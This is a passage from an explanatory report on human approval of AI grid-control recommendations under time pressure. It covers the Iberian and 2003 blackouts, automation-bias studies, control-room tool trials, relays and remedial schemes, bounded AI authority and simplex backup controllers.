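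An AI assistant might have taken only a few seconds to recommend connecting more reactors. If an operator had approved this by 12:32:25 and the reactors had switched on quickly, some could have been working before the Granada transformer tripped. But at 12:32:00 the voltages were still below 420 kilovolts, within Spain's permitted range, so the operator would have had to trust a forecast of a kind of collapse that Europe had never seen. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. That supports having more capacity ready beforehand, but it doesn't show that reactors switched on halfway through the voltage rise would have been enough.

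Spain's rules also left little time between a warning and a trip. They allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage. Others tripped at lower voltages than the rules permitted. An alarm at 420 kilovolts, the usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe, would have warned operators less than a minute before the Granada trip. Voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's full report reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). That was too short to count as a violation under ENTSO-E's method for classifying incidents, which requires a high voltage to last more than 30 seconds.

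The ten minutes before 12:32 offered a more realistic chance. The grid had been through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions, and the second ended at 12:22. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Once the grid calmed down, they connected some, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, and they could have reconnected more. But pv magazine reported that they couldn't see in real time how far the reactive power absorbed by plants fell short of what the grid needed. Without that figure, an approver would have had little reason to insist on more reactors, and another oscillation could have made connecting them the wrong choice.

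Earlier, between 12:03 and 12:22, operators had contributed to the collapse by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how the direct-current link to France operated. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes how these measures calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. The operators were following a procedure agreed between France and Spain, and voltage stayed within its permitted range, so a second approver would probably have agreed with them. A review would have been useful only if the reviewer had considered how the measures would affect voltage ten minutes later, as well as whether they would stop the oscillations.

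Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argues that its reactors worked properly and that such equipment can't replace plants that continuously adjust to changes in voltage. It says it had planned the day assuming that plants would follow the rules, and that some did not. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, but the panel also found that several conventional plants had provided less voltage control than required. The panel still recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors, because manual switching had been too slow.

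The last human decisions with a realistic chance of preventing the blackout came before 12:32:00. During the next minute, an approval could have helped only if someone had already prepared the action and the equipment could carry it out within seconds.

### Computing loads that drop within seconds

Demand can also change too quickly for approval. Data centres can disconnect or switch to backup power when voltage dips, and a grid fault can make several do this at once. If the 50,000-megawatt example grid described earlier lost 1,000 megawatts of data-centre demand, frequency would start to rise by 0.15 hertz per second, as fast as it falls when the same grid loses a 1,000-megawatt power plant.

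On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about computing loads, which include AI training and cryptocurrency mining. NERC had seen large drops in demand and oscillations that happened within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, most of which involve work done before a disturbance. Grid planners should collect data on how each site responds to voltage changes, study what would happen if many sites dropped out together, and fix weaknesses that could disconnect sites after an ordinary fault. Grid companies should also test new sites and install recorders to capture disturbances.

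Only the seventh action concerns live instructions. NERC wants control rooms to be able to contact computing sites and issue instructions by voice, SCADA or other means to prevent emergencies. An operator could use this to ask a data centre to reduce its demand over the next ten minutes, but it wouldn't help with a drop that is over in two seconds. The update says companies "must implement" the seven actions, but the alert states that they aren't mandatory and that NERC won't penalise a company for ignoring them. Companies still had to report on their progress by 3 August.

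### Late, stale and skipped approvals

Under time pressure, approval can fail because it comes too late, because it applies to a grid that has since changed, or because someone acts without it.

The import cut in Italy was late. The most direct way to prevent such a delay is to work backwards from the deadline to find the latest time for approval. The overloaded line has a 900-second limit. The calls take 60 seconds and the faster plants need 267 seconds to bring the flow down to 500 megawatts, so both approvals have to be in by 573 seconds. The approvers' screen should show that time rather than the 900-second limit. If they haven't decided by then, the control room should move on to its next option instead of waiting.

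A stale approval was right for an earlier state of the grid. Suppose a 60-megawatt data centre on the receiving side switched to backup power when the first line tripped, and that nine-tenths of its supply normally comes over the remaining line. The assistant measures 580 megawatts on that line while the data centre is disconnected. Both approvers accept the move, but the data centre then reconnects and the flow rises to 634 megawatts. The approved move would now leave 544 megawatts on the line. The operator also no longer has 15 minutes to act, because 634 megawatts is above the 600-megawatt emergency rating.

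The risk grows with the age of the measurements. If an important change happens on average once every 30 minutes, and at random, the chance of at least one within $t$ minutes is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/30}$$

In the time budget, the assistant uses measurements taken at 60 seconds, and the calls to the plants end at 540. The chance of an important change over those eight minutes is about 23%, whereas over two minutes it would be about 6%. A five-minute approval token doesn't solve this, because a token issued by the first approver at 360 seconds is still valid at 540, when the measurements are eight minutes old. The gate should therefore record the age of both the measurements and the approval, and show the second approver the current flow beside the one used in the proposal. When it rechecks the flow before releasing the command, it should also recheck the deadline.

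Any decision can become outdated, whether or not AI is involved. Disconnecting reactors in Spain made sense while voltage was low, but some were still disconnected when the voltage started to rise.

Sometimes operators skip approval. An operator might, for example, phone the plants even though the second approver hasn't answered. This failure is harder to notice than the other two because the overload clears in time and the operator's instructions may be correct. A company that counts only how often its operators clear overloads before the deadline will record it as a success. A relay that trips a line does not skip approval, because engineers decided beforehand when it should act.

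Preventing one of these failures can cause another. Longer-lasting approvals make a command less likely to miss its deadline, but more likely to be out of date. Extra checks for changes take time, and tight deadlines tempt operators to act without approval. To see which problem it has, a company should log when the assistant's measurements were taken, when each person approved, when the command went out, when the equipment finished moving, and what the deadline was. If the second approval was logged after the command went out, someone probably signed afterwards to make the record look complete.

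## How people review recommendations under time pressure

An operator can approve the generation move well before the deadline, with fresh measurements and a valid token, without checking the recommendation itself. Suppose the assistant's screen shows "move 100 megawatts, predicted flow 490", and the operator approves because 490 is below the limit of 500. If $s$ is really 0.75, the flow will fall only to 505, which is still over the limit.

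### Four ways to approve without checking

In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though better evidence is available. For example, the control room's contingency analysis might show 505 megawatts on the next screen, but the operator either doesn't look at it or looks and believes the assistant anyway.

In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Suppose the assistant reports the overloaded line but not a transformer two substations away that is also over its limit. The operator approves a good generation move but misses the transformer, which a routine check of the displays would have revealed. Rejecting proposals more often wouldn't help, because the proposal was good. Commission and omission errors are the two forms of automation bias.

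Operators lose awareness over months. An operator who works out generation moves by hand learns that $s$ is about 0.9 on most days and lower when a certain line is out. After a year of approving the assistant's figures, the same operator may be unable to tell whether 0.9 is plausible today. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a design paper from the French grid operator RTE, ranks over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of such tools. It also mentions that an operator can need months of manual study to learn an unfamiliar system, so lost skill would probably be slow to rebuild.

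Operators can approve proposals out of habit even if they don't particularly trust the assistant. After 200 sound proposals, clicking to approve is routine. NERC's white paper on AI warns that operators may fall into quickly pressing an "OK" button. Requiring them to acknowledge each suggestion doesn't solve this. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated chemical plant where participants who agree with the AI must acknowledge its suggestion before following it. The acknowledgement records their agreement, but they could have agreed without reading the suggestion.

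People often call all of this "over-reliance". Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that the word hides several causes, and that the usual responses, more training or new procedures, don't address all of them. For instance, an operator who doesn't trust the assistant too much can still miss the transformer because the alarm drew attention to the line.

### An aid that was usually right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on the first two errors in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on the simulator that the later crew experiment also used. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and half had only the instruments.

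The flights contained 100 events, according to Skitka. The aid was right about 88, silent about 6 and wrong about 6.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students with only the instruments missed 3% of the same events. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

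Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the result should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. But the students with the aid also did better overall. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6.2 on the others, so the aid was worth having if a mistake on one of those 12 events cost less than

$$\frac{11.2}{6.2} \approx 1.8$$

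times as much as a mistake on an ordinary event. On a grid the ratio could be in the thousands. A clumsy routine adjustment wastes some fuel, whereas approving the wrong breaker operation can black out a region.

On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They believed it made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so telling operators that an assistant makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

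Overall accuracy is just as misleading as a way to judge reviewers. If 2% of proposals are wrong, an operator who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time. Compare the single checker from the earlier example, who stops 72% of wrong proposals and rejects 3% of good ones:

$$0.98 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.72 = 0.965$$

The careful reviewer scores 96.5%, which is lower than the score of a reviewer who doesn't read the proposals at all. A company that rates its operators on this score, or on how often they agree with the assistant, will reward the wrong people. It needs to measure separately how often operators stop wrong proposals and how often they reject good ones.

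### What time pressure adds

Skitka and colleagues didn't compare hurried people with unhurried ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did, with 28 participants who judged tissue images with help from an AI. The experiment measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, using a version of the "weight of advice":

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

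On a scale from 0 (the person ignored the AI) to 1 (the person adopted its answer), the average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). At these averages, an operator who thought the overloaded line needed a move of 110 megawatts, when the assistant proposed 100, would end up at 105.2 without time pressure and 104.6 with it.

Two earlier papers appear to draw on the same experiment, so they add detail more than independent support. According to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the AI made participants more accurate on average, and time pressure had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But when people followed wrong advice, their average error was 19.4 points without time pressure and 27.8 with it. This comparison is only descriptive and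 the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would be another failure that doesn't show up in the overall average.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also reports that participants' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, even though they relied on the AI more. An operator who has rushed a review may therefore feel just as sure of it. Asking operators how confident they are after they see the advice could be misleading, because in *Stuck on Suggestions* people who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Those who were more confident before seeing its advice relied on it slightly less.

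*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy. Hurried participants were worse at switching to the AI's answer when it was right and at keeping their own when the AI was wrong. Time pressure therefore seems to make people worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as more trusting of the AI.

These effects are much smaller than the one Skitka and colleagues found, where having an aid raised the share of missed events from 3% to 41%. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but three more minutes probably won't fix a review if the operator was going to consult only the assistant anyway.

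### Studies in control rooms

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has one of the first AI recommendation tools in a working control room. The tool, GridOptions, looks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes switching actions to prevent them. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator went through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, four operators needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69.

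Three of the operators then did larger tasks while the researchers recorded them. All three used the tool in almost the same way, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, which were to open the substation diagram and read the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. That is reasonable when the plan is the usual one, but an operator who skipped the diagram would miss a change to a single switch.

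Viebahn and colleagues show that operators can use GridOptions, but acknowledge that they never gave the operators a poor suggestion, so it remains unclear whether operators would catch its mistakes. They also note that a heavier workload or more stress might change the outcome. Koster (2025) describes this stress in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based on observation at TenneT. Unexpected overloads leave operators less time to improve their decisions, so they have to accept worse solutions, and they gather the information from scattered tools.

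An American test found the opposite of over-reliance. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a prototype called ACAT with one expert, a research engineer who had worked for several utilities, in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In trials of about ten minutes, he had to find and fix problems on a simulated grid, sometimes with ACAT's recommendations and sometimes without.

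*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which a grid operator mostly ignored the recommendations of a tool called ACAT. The tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and its suggestions often departed from normal practice. The operator was slightly slower with ACAT, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. His heart rate indicated a higher workload with the tool in three of the six scenarios with enough data, and clearly indicated a lower workload in only one. The operating manual for the exercise allowed 15 minutes to correct the most dangerous voltage problems, so a tool that adds work could do harm even if the operator rejects everything it proposes.

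One engineer's distrust of a clumsy prototype is weak evidence that operators will stay sceptical. Operators would find a later version easier to believe if it used substation names and followed local practice, even when it was wrong.

AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, could supply better evidence. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. CORDIS reports no results from operators. The project's coordinator, Bessa, planned to bring its software components together at RTE in April 2026 (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). The project runs until March 2027.

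None of these control-room studies gave a certified operator a wrong recommendation and a deadline. The error rates come from students and other professions, so a company shouldn't copy them into a grid risk assessment. Skitka's students had a few minutes of practice, nobody to consult and nothing at stake, whereas a certified operator has years of training, colleagues at the next desk and contingency analysis that works without the assistant.

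Certified grid operators will probably also rely too much on automation, both by missing problems it doesn't flag (omission errors) and by following its wrong advice (commission errors). Professional pilots have shown the same tendency, and in one study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Each company will have to measure how often its own operators make these errors.

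### When a quick decision is a good one

A careful operator may approve a recommendation in eight seconds. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, experienced people usually recognise a situation as similar to one they have seen before and think of an action that suits it, without comparing a list of options.

*Digital Twin + AI*, by Choi, Jain and Zhang, applies the model to grid operators. The operator sees an alarm, recalls a similar case, and considers an action based on it. The operator then runs a study or simulation to check whether the action will work. If it looks wrong, the operator changes it and tests again. If it looks right, the operator gives the instructions, checks whether they achieved the goal, and reassesses the situation if they didn't. Testing one likely action at a time suits a 15-minute limit better than ranking ten actions.

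Marot and colleagues also think experts can decide well and quickly, even in difficult situations. They describe newer operators as more dependent on slow, deliberate reasoning, which can make them run out of time or focus so hard on one problem that they miss new information. The engineer who tested ACAT solved one easy scenario from memory, too quickly for the researchers to collect enough heart data to analyse. However, he may have been remembering an earlier trial, because the researchers reused their scenarios.

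Good advice can also help people who are short of time. In the pathology experiment, the AI improved average accuracy, and the researchers found no significant evidence that time pressure changed the benefit. The grid assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) takes less than three seconds to produce recommendations and leaves the final decision to the operator. For an operator who would otherwise have guessed, a recommendation that is right 98% of the time is a large improvement.

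Recognition probably does not protect against the errors that matter most here, though. An expert would probably reject a proposal to open a breaker unrelated to the overload, but a 100-megawatt move based on the wrong $s$ looks exactly like one that worked last month. Marot and colleagues warn that experts can become overconfident and overlook unusual information, and here the only unusual information may be that a line in another area is out of service. The "Will this work?" step could catch the error if the operator runs it on independent data. If the assistant supplies both the action and the simulation, the operator checks only whether the plan looks familiar.

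Operators develop expert intuition through training and feedback on their own decisions, so an assistant that takes over the routine cases removes some of the practice that makes quick approval safe.

### Remedies and their cost in time

In the earlier time budget, a fast assistant left about 220 of the 900 seconds unused. A company could use some of that time for a better review. The times below are illustrative, since the experiments didn't measure these steps in a control room.

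One option is to ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the recommendation. An operator who knows that $s$ is nearer 0.75 today would write down 107 megawatts. When the assistant proposes 100, the operator has a specific question to ask about the difference. This step might take 45 seconds, or longer for someone new to that part of the grid.

Some evidence supports having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they answered first, though they also took longer. Its own experiment was designed to test whether time pressure has a different effect when people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation than when they answer after. Answering first is only a partial defence, because people in the pathology experiment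 gave their own estimates first and still moved about halfway to the AI's answer.

Reading predicted consequences takes less time, perhaps 20 seconds. GridOptions gives operators several options with the evidence for and against each, which its designers expect to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Viebahn and colleagues didn't test this, because they included no bad options. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, advice from generative AI led to more accurate decisions than advice with no explanation or with a standard explanation of the model's output. That supports giving reasons in general, though persuasive reasons can also make a wrong proposal more convincing.

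Which consequence operators see probably matters more than how many they see. "Predicted flow 490" encourages operators to agree, while "This works only if $s$ is at least 0.8" shows them what to check. The second wording follows from the same calculation, since 580 minus 80 is 500. Nobody appears to have tested it on operators. The bare prompt "Verify" didn't help in the crew experiment.

The software could also warn operators when its own advice is likely to be wrong. One of the AI4REALNET components Bessa lists is a tool for predicting an AI agent's failures. A warning takes a second or two to read and would let operators spend the most time on the proposals that need it. But operators could make a new kind of omission error by treating the absence of a warning as proof that a proposal is sound.

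Sending operators fewer requests, in a better order, requires no extra time from them. An operator who does nothing else has three minutes per request at 20 requests an hour, and ten minutes at six. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, link an overload of tasks and alerts in industrial control rooms to decision fatigue and greater reliance on mental shortcuts. Marot and colleagues want a single interface that puts tasks in order of priority and shows only the information relevant to each. This should help reduce habitual approval, but the evidence is indirect, and operators can more easily miss whatever the ranking leaves out.

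The right amount of detail also depends on how soon the operator has to act. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, had TenneT operators think aloud in two sessions. As real time approached, forecasts became more certain but time pressure rose. They therefore propose that the operator and the AI explore several scenarios a day ahead, prepare a robust set of plans within the day, and settle on a single plan in real time, with the operator narrowing the search. The sessions didn't test whether these designs reduce errors.

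Seeded test errors are deliberately wrong proposals that a company mixes in with the real ones. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. None of the experiments on AI advice described above tested this remedy, so it has the weakest direct support. But it would at least show whether reviewers catch the planted errors, while ordinary logs don't show whether an eight-second approval came from an expert who recognised the situation or from someone who read nothing.

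At three minutes each, 50 tests would take two and a half hours of an operator's time, spread over months. If the operator missed 14 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 17% and 42%, a rough estimate but far better than none. The gate must make it impossible to release a planted proposal, and the company should stop the tests during a disturbance, when losing three minutes could leave the operator too little time to move generation.

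Training takes operators away from the desk for hours, but it takes no time during an emergency. In the crew experiment, teaching participants about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. Simulator sessions should therefore include problems that the assistant doesn't mention, as well as bad proposals, and the company should check whether this practice reduces omissions.

Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to preserve operators' skill. Operators could also work out some real generation moves without the assistant. By the earlier figures, this adds about 160 seconds per move, so the company should reserve it for small adjustments during quiet hours. Afterwards, the operator can compare the result with the assistant's to see which had the better value of $s$.

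## Actions approved in advance

Nobody can review a proposal in the fraction of a second that a relay takes to trip a line. For events this fast, people decide beforehand what the equipment should do and under which conditions, and the event then triggers the action. Grid operators used such advance authorisation long before AI.

### Relays and automatic load shedding

The most common protective device on high-voltage lines is the impedance relay, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of August 2003. The relay divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current:

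$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance $Z$ drops. The relay compares $Z$ with three zones. The first covers the nearest 80% of the line, and a fault there trips the breaker with no added delay. The second reaches just past the far end and adds a short delay so that a relay closer to the fault can act first. The third reaches well beyond the line and has a longer delay because it is a backup.

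An engineer calculates and recommends the relay settings, and the company approves them, perhaps years before a fault. Actuation follows when $Z$ stays inside a zone for long enough. Settings on neighbouring lines must also be coordinated. NERC proposed standards to keep relays operating in the intended sequence and to train staff on them.

Under-frequency load shedding works similarly but disconnects customers instead of faulty equipment. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) describes it as the grid's emergency brake. When frequency falls below a preset threshold, relays cut a preset share of demand, and lower thresholds trigger further cuts. NERC's criteria cover shortages of up to 25%.

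Suppose demand is 50,000 megawatts and the grid suddenly loses 12,500 megawatts of generation. If the remaining 37,500 megawatts come from spinning machines with an $H$ of 4 seconds, frequency initially falls at 2.5 hertz per second and passes 59.5 hertz after 0.2 seconds. If each stage cuts 7% of demand, or 3,500 megawatts, three stages leave a shortage of 2,000 megawatts, and a fourth would cut 1,500 megawatts more than necessary. Planners accept this imprecision because there is no time to calculate the exact amount.

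### Remedial action schemes and arming

A remedial action scheme is a pre-studied automatic response to a specified event. *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (2025) describes its parts as a detector, some logic and an action. It is meant to keep the whole grid running, whereas an ordinary relay protects a piece of equipment. Engineers use several names for such schemes, and *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (2025) uses a broader term that also covers under-frequency load shedding.

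A scheme could protect the two parallel lines in the worked example by disconnecting 100 megawatts of generation on the sending side and starting a 100-megawatt battery on the receiving side if either line trips. If $s$ is 0.9, the flow on the remaining line would drop from 580 to 490 megawatts in about a second.

At night, when the lines are lightly loaded, the same response would disconnect a power plant for no reason. Operators therefore "arm" some schemes only when the grid needs them. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a binding standard, gives the example of a scheme that must be armed when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. That threshold would suit these lines, because at higher flows, losing one could push the other past its continuous rating.

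Suppose the flow passes 500 megawatts at 2 p.m. and the operator arms the scheme. When a line trips at 2:40, the scheme acts by itself. The operator made the decision 40 minutes earlier and had time to check that the battery was charged and that no crew was working at the plant. If the scheme arms itself from a flow measurement, nobody makes those checks.

| Mechanism | Recommendation | Approval | Trigger for actuation |
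|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Engineers calculate settings | The owner accepts them | Measured voltage and current |
| Under-frequency load shedding | Planners propose thresholds and shares | Grid companies adopt them | Measured frequency |
| Remedial action scheme | The owner designs it | The reliability coordinator accepts the design, and an operator may also arm it | The named event |
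| Load shedding by an operator | The operator or an assistant proposes it | The operator decides, under authority granted earlier | The operator's command |

Approval of a remedial action scheme can be more thorough than any approval in a control room. Under NERC's standard, the owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which has four months to review it. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than others to have a stake in the scheme.

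The review also covers mistaken operation. If one faulty component triggers the scheme, the grid must stay stable and within its limits, without cascading failures. NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes from this test, but only if neither a mistaken operation nor a failure to operate could contribute to cascading failures or instability.

### August 2003 and the authority to disconnect customers

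Operators can also disconnect customers by hand, and in an emergency they have standing authority to do so without asking a superior. The best-known case in which they could have used this authority but didn't is the blackout of 14 August 2003.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, failed at 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the utility's 345-kilovolt lines went out of service after touching trees. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis–Star, tripped. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada had no power.

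Sammis–Star hadn't touched a tree. Voltage at its Star end had fallen to 90.8% of normal, and the line was carrying 120% of its rated current. A relay using those figures would calculate

$$\frac{0.908}{1.20} \approx 0.76$$

of the impedance it would find at normal voltage and full rated current. The real relay tripped the line because the low impedance looked like a short circuit. Long-reaching backup zones then tripped many other lines for the same reason, which left operators less time to respond.

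The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. This would have raised the voltage to 95.9% and lowered the current to 101% of the rating. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to disconnect demand, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand in the 24 minutes between the loss of the third large line and the Sammis–Star trip.

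FirstEnergy's written procedures for overloads already included disconnecting customers, so a lack of permission wasn't the main problem. For most of the afternoon, its operators didn't know that they had an emergency, and they had no simulator training for one. Few of the breakers that supplied customers had remote control, so even an operator who decided to act at 15:45 might not have been able to disconnect 1,500 megawatts in time.

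To remove a reason for hesitation, the Task Force nevertheless recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect operators from lawsuits if they disconnect customers under approved guidelines, and state publicly that doing so isn't a sign of operator failure. An operator who sheds load causes a certain, visible outage to prevent one that may never happen. The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand, so counting only megawatts, shedding 1,500 would have been worthwhile if it removed even a 2.4% chance of that outcome. Few people would feel comfortable explaining this to the customers they disconnected, so operators need to know beforehand that their company will support them.

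An operator with standing authority to shed load still judges each case, unlike a relay. The company gives up only a second person's review. Any dual-authorisation rule should therefore exempt emergency load shedding, in line with the exceptions in the security standards. An AI assistant could recommend how much demand to cut and where, and the operator could act on the recommendation immediately. Giving the assistant authority to cut demand is a different decision, because no person would then judge each case as it arises.

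### What a company could authorise an AI system to do

CISA and its partners urge caution about any AI with active control. If a company wants it anyway, a fixed list of responses is the easiest option to review. For example, the AI could choose among five plans that engineers have already studied, each tied to a named event. Reviewers can test every plan, including what happens if the AI chooses it at the wrong time. But the list won't cover everything. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) points out that operating procedures can't address every scenario and often rely on the operator's expertise.

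A bounded range gives the AI more freedom. For the overloaded line, the company might let it move up to 100 megawatts between the two plants. The reviewers should then ask what the worst move in that range would do, as NERC does for schemes that operate by mistake. If the AI moved 100 megawatts in the wrong direction, the flow would rise from 580 to 670, well above the 600-megawatt emergency rating. To keep a wrong move below 600, the limit would have to be

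$$\frac{600 - 580}{0.9} \approx 22 \text{ megawatts}$$

The company could instead permit moves of up to 100 megawatts, only in the helpful direction, and have software outside the AI enforce this. The limit also has to cover the total of all the AI's moves.

A veto window can be added to either arrangement, but it is a weak safeguard alone. Suppose operators look at half of the announcements in time and stop 72% of the wrong actions they look at, the rate from the earlier single-checker example. The veto then stops only 36% of wrong actions. The company should authorise only actions it would accept even if nobody looked. For generation, it may be better to start changing output at once and let the operator interrupt, since plants that change by 20 megawatts a minute will have changed by only 20 megawatts in a 60-second window. Opening breaker K can't be interrupted halfway, so it shouldn't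 depend on a veto.

### A learned controller with a simple backup

The simplex design lets a complicated controller run the equipment while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't keep it safe. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in mission-critical engineering, credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. The simpler controller only has to maintain or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it doesn't have to perform as well as the main one.

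*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on a simulated microgrid (a small local grid) with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to a power imbalance. Voltage had to stay within 3% of its target.

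The researchers first derived a function $h$ of the microgrid's state $x$. When $h$ is positive, the backup can provably keep the voltage within limits from then on. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module considers the network's proposed command $u$ and hands control to the backup if

$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \leq 0$$

where $\hat{h}(x,u)$ is the predicted value of $h$ one step later and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest possible error in that prediction. It also switches if the state is so close to the edge of its allowed range that it could leave within one step.

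The neural network reached the target voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the microgrid's configuration, compared with 102 to 116 for the backup. The module never intervened in those runs. Damare and colleagues then substituted a bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched to the backup after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

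The reviewers of such a system would approve the backup, the proof and the switching rule. They wouldn't need to understand the neural network, which Damare and colleagues could even retrain while the backup was in control. But the proof depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid, whose voltages differed from those in the more detailed simulator by at most 0.21%. A large transmission grid would be much harder to model this accurately.

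For the overloaded line, the backup could be a short program that orders the slower plants to move generation at 10 megawatts a minute. A simple version of $h$ is the time left minus the time this program needs:

$$h = t - \frac{F - 500}{10\,s}$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes left and $F$ is the flow. With $F$ at 580 and $s$ at 0.9, the program needs 8.9 minutes, so the AI can try its own plan for about six. If $s$ is really 0.75, the program needs 10.7 minutes and has to take over after 4.3. A decision module with the wrong $s$ would wait too long, and the "verified" backup would miss the deadline. The safe choice is to assume the lower value, which leaves the AI less time.

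*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in robots. The main controller has more freedom when designers can certify a larger safe region for the backup controller. Jäger and colleagues enlarge that region by switching among several backups, and their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

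A grid's fallback must also be acceptable to the people it affects. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a power fallback that returns to ordinary scheduling under the single-loss rule and rotates any outages among customers, while sparing clinics and elevators. Planners would test it in drills beforehand.

### Research on learned emergency control

Most research on fast AI control of grids uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. A common task is under-voltage load shedding. Conventional relays disconnect customers in steps when local voltage falls below set thresholds (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, 2020). *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) says this often cuts off far more demand than necessary. A learned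 controller can choose where and how much to cut, but usually has no safety guarantee. Vu and colleagues tried to add one, using a standard test grid with 39 connection points.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2019) reported that its first learned controller reduced the number of customers affected by simulated emergencies by 20 to 65%, and recovery time by 16% on average. A larger project followed, with Google and the utility PacifiCorp among the partners. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes tests on an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 connection points and a real grid with 20,000. Using PacifiCorp's models and data, the controller responded about 20% faster than an existing industrial application, with a 70% improvement in the amount of generation disconnected.

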